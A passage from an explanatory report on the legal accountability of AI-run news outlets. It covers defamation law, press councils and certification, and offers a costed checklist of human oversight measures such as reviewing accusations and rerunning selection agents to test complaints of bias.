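Other legal systems give less protection to a publisher that didn't review a story. In England, a defamation claimant doesn't have to prove fault. A publisher that can't prove the statement true may have a defence if it reasonably believed that publishing it was in the public interest, but that is hard to argue if the publisher didn't know the statement existed. Swedish law goes further. Each periodical has a responsible publisher, a named person with the power to decide its contents. A rule that long predates AI treats everything in the periodical as published with that person's knowledge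 and consent, so not having read a story is no excuse.

### Why slant is rarely unlawful

Defamation law protects people from false statements, so an outlet that reports all of one party's real scandals and none of its rival's does not defame anyone. Broadcasters in some countries have duties such as due impartiality, but newspapers and websites generally don't. The US Supreme Court ruled in 1974 that Florida could not force newspapers to print replies from candidates they had criticised, and a law requiring websites to be balanced would face the same objection.

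Regulators have been reluctant to treat false claims of neutrality as misleading advertising. In 2004 the advocacy groups MoveOn.org and Common Cause asked the US Federal Trade Commission to act against Fox News's slogan "Fair and Balanced". The commission's chairman, Timothy Muris, dismissed the petition, saying the agency would have to evaluate the content of the news, which the First Amendment leaves to the public.

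A more specific promise would be easier to enforce. "Unbiased news" is close to an opinion, but an investigator can check claims such as "a person reads every article" or "every political story cites both main parties" without deciding what fair coverage looks like. The law therefore slightly favours vague claims of neutrality, though readers should probably prefer precise ones.

### Press councils and certification

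Press councils fill part of this gap by hearing complaints against publications that accept their rules. Finland's Council for Mass Media stated in 2019 that the choices built into news automation are editorial decisions, for which the editor-in-chief is responsible. Impress, a British press regulator, tells publishers in its 2023 code to use human editorial oversight to reduce the risk of publishing false AI-generated material. The Italian Order's code, in force since June 2025, allows AI to assist journalists but not to replace them.

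An outlet without an editor could fit Finland's approach if its operator agreed to act as editor-in-chief and answer for the agents' choices. Redazione Zero's method conflicts with the Italian rule, but the Order can discipline only its own members, not a software developer who has never joined. Professional discipline is therefore least likely to reach the outlets with the least human involvement.

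Salmeri built Redazione Zero's system and currently rules on complaints about it, which is a conflict of interest however conscientious the publisher is. Membership of a council would still help, because the council could hear appeals. But most complaints concern a particular article, so councils aren't well equipped to judge a pattern of omissions over six months. Many of their codes also let newspapers be partisan as long as they separate comment from fact.

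Certification examines the organisation instead. Reporters Without Borders started the Journalism Trust Initiative, which was published as a European standard in 2019. It asks outlets to disclose information such as their ownership, funding, editorial guidelines and how they handle errors. An external auditor can then check whether the outlet does what it says.

The initiative certifies procedures, not content, so using AI need not disqualify an outlet. Redazione Zero already has a public charter, a named publisher and a deadline for complaints, but it might have more trouble with requirements that assume a newsroom staff. Reporters Without Borders also led the drafting of the 2023 Paris Charter on AI and Journalism, which says that human agency must remain central to editorial decisions. A certificate would be useful evidence about independence, but an openly partisan outlet could earn one,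 so it shouldn't count as evidence of neutral coverage.

### Is it enough for a person to set the rules?

Salmeri and Merket both place responsibility at the level of the system. Their position is stronger than critics tend to allow. The editor-in-chief of a large newspaper doesn't read every article either, but answers for the hiring, standards and procedures that produced it. Human editors also don't always explain their decisions well. White's wire editor gave a reason for rejecting each story, and some of his reasons amounted to personal dislike.

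The objection is that a newspaper editor who receives a complaint can question the people who made the choice, but at Redazione Zero no person decided to run one mayor's scandal and skip another's. A charter can't explain the choice, because "important to the public" fits either decision, and the model's own explanation is unreliable. Someone can accept the consequences of a decision without being able to justify it, and a politician who asks for a justification is entitled to more than an apology.

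An operator with good logs can rerun an editorial decision, which a newspaper can't do. Suppose a councillor from party A complains that the outlet skipped a story about a rival's unpaid taxes. The operator reloads that morning's candidate stories and runs the selecting agent 100 times, then another 100 times with the rival's party changed to A. If the agent picks the story in 14 of the first 100 runs and 12 of the second, there is no sign that party made the difference, and the low rate suggests that the story was weak beside the others that day. If the figures are 14 and 45, the operator has found a fault to repair.

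This tests the suspicion that prompted the complaint, which is usually what the complainant cares about, though it doesn't recover the reason for the original choice. It requires the operator to have kept the rejected candidates and the exact configuration, and to publish the result even if it is embarrassing. Without those commitments, an operator who says "I set the rules" is offering little more than an apology.

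Whoever sets the rules also has to monitor the stories they produce. An editor who reads the front page every day would notice after a few weeks that all the scandals involved one party. A person who reviews no stories might never notice, so someone has to count the coverage by party. A rule-setter who does this every month and acts on the totals can fairly claim to be in charge of the outlet's slant. But a monthly count will not repair the reputation of somebody the outlet wrongly called a fraud, so a person should read any story that accuses someone of wrongdoing before it is published.

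### A minimum checklist

The costs below are estimates for an outlet that publishes 20 stories a day, including four that contain accusations against a named person or company, and receives five complaints a week.

| Item | What it provides | Likely cost |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and contact details of the responsible person, plus a list of owners, funders and clients | Someone to complain to or sue | A few hours, and the operator's anonymity |
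| A label at the top of each article saying whether a person checked it | Informed readers and, in the EU, legal compliance | A day's programming |
| A person reads and checks every accusation before publication | Protection for the people in the story, and evidence of care in court | About nine hours a week at 20 minutes each, and slower publication |
| Complaints, including complaints about omissions, answered by a person within 48 hours | Reasons and remedies | Two to three hours a week at half an hour each |
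| A public list of corrections and rejected complaints | A check on one-sided corrections | A few minutes per complaint |
| Logs of prompts, model versions, candidates and rejected sources | Reruns and outside audits | Under a dollar a month for storage, but possible legal exposure |
| Reruns in response to complaints of political bias | A test of the suspected cause | About $22 for 200 runs at 11 cents each |
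| A monthly count of stories and complaints by party | Early warning of a slant | About three hours a month |
| An outside body that hears appeals | A decision by someone other than the operator | A membership fee, and loss of the final say |

The storage estimate of about seven gigabytes allows 100 kilobytes for each of the 71,796 items that RuntimeWire's system processed in 11 weeks, most of which it never published. The rerun estimate uses RuntimeWire's approximate cost per story. Repeating only the selection step would cost less.

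The work would take staff roughly 12 or 13 hours a week, most of it spent reading accusations. That would about double the 10 to 15 hours that Dakota Carrasco puts into The Dissent. An operator who can't spare the time could publish fewer accusations, or follow Redazione Zero and give up crime and court reporting, but the outlet's picture of politics would be less complete. Liability insurance is another expense, and an operator should check whether the policy excludes claims arising from AI.

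Anonymous operators are least likely to adopt the items that are easiest to carry out. Acutus could have listed its owners and clients in an afternoon, but its articles would then have been worth much less to anyone paying for coverage that looked independent.
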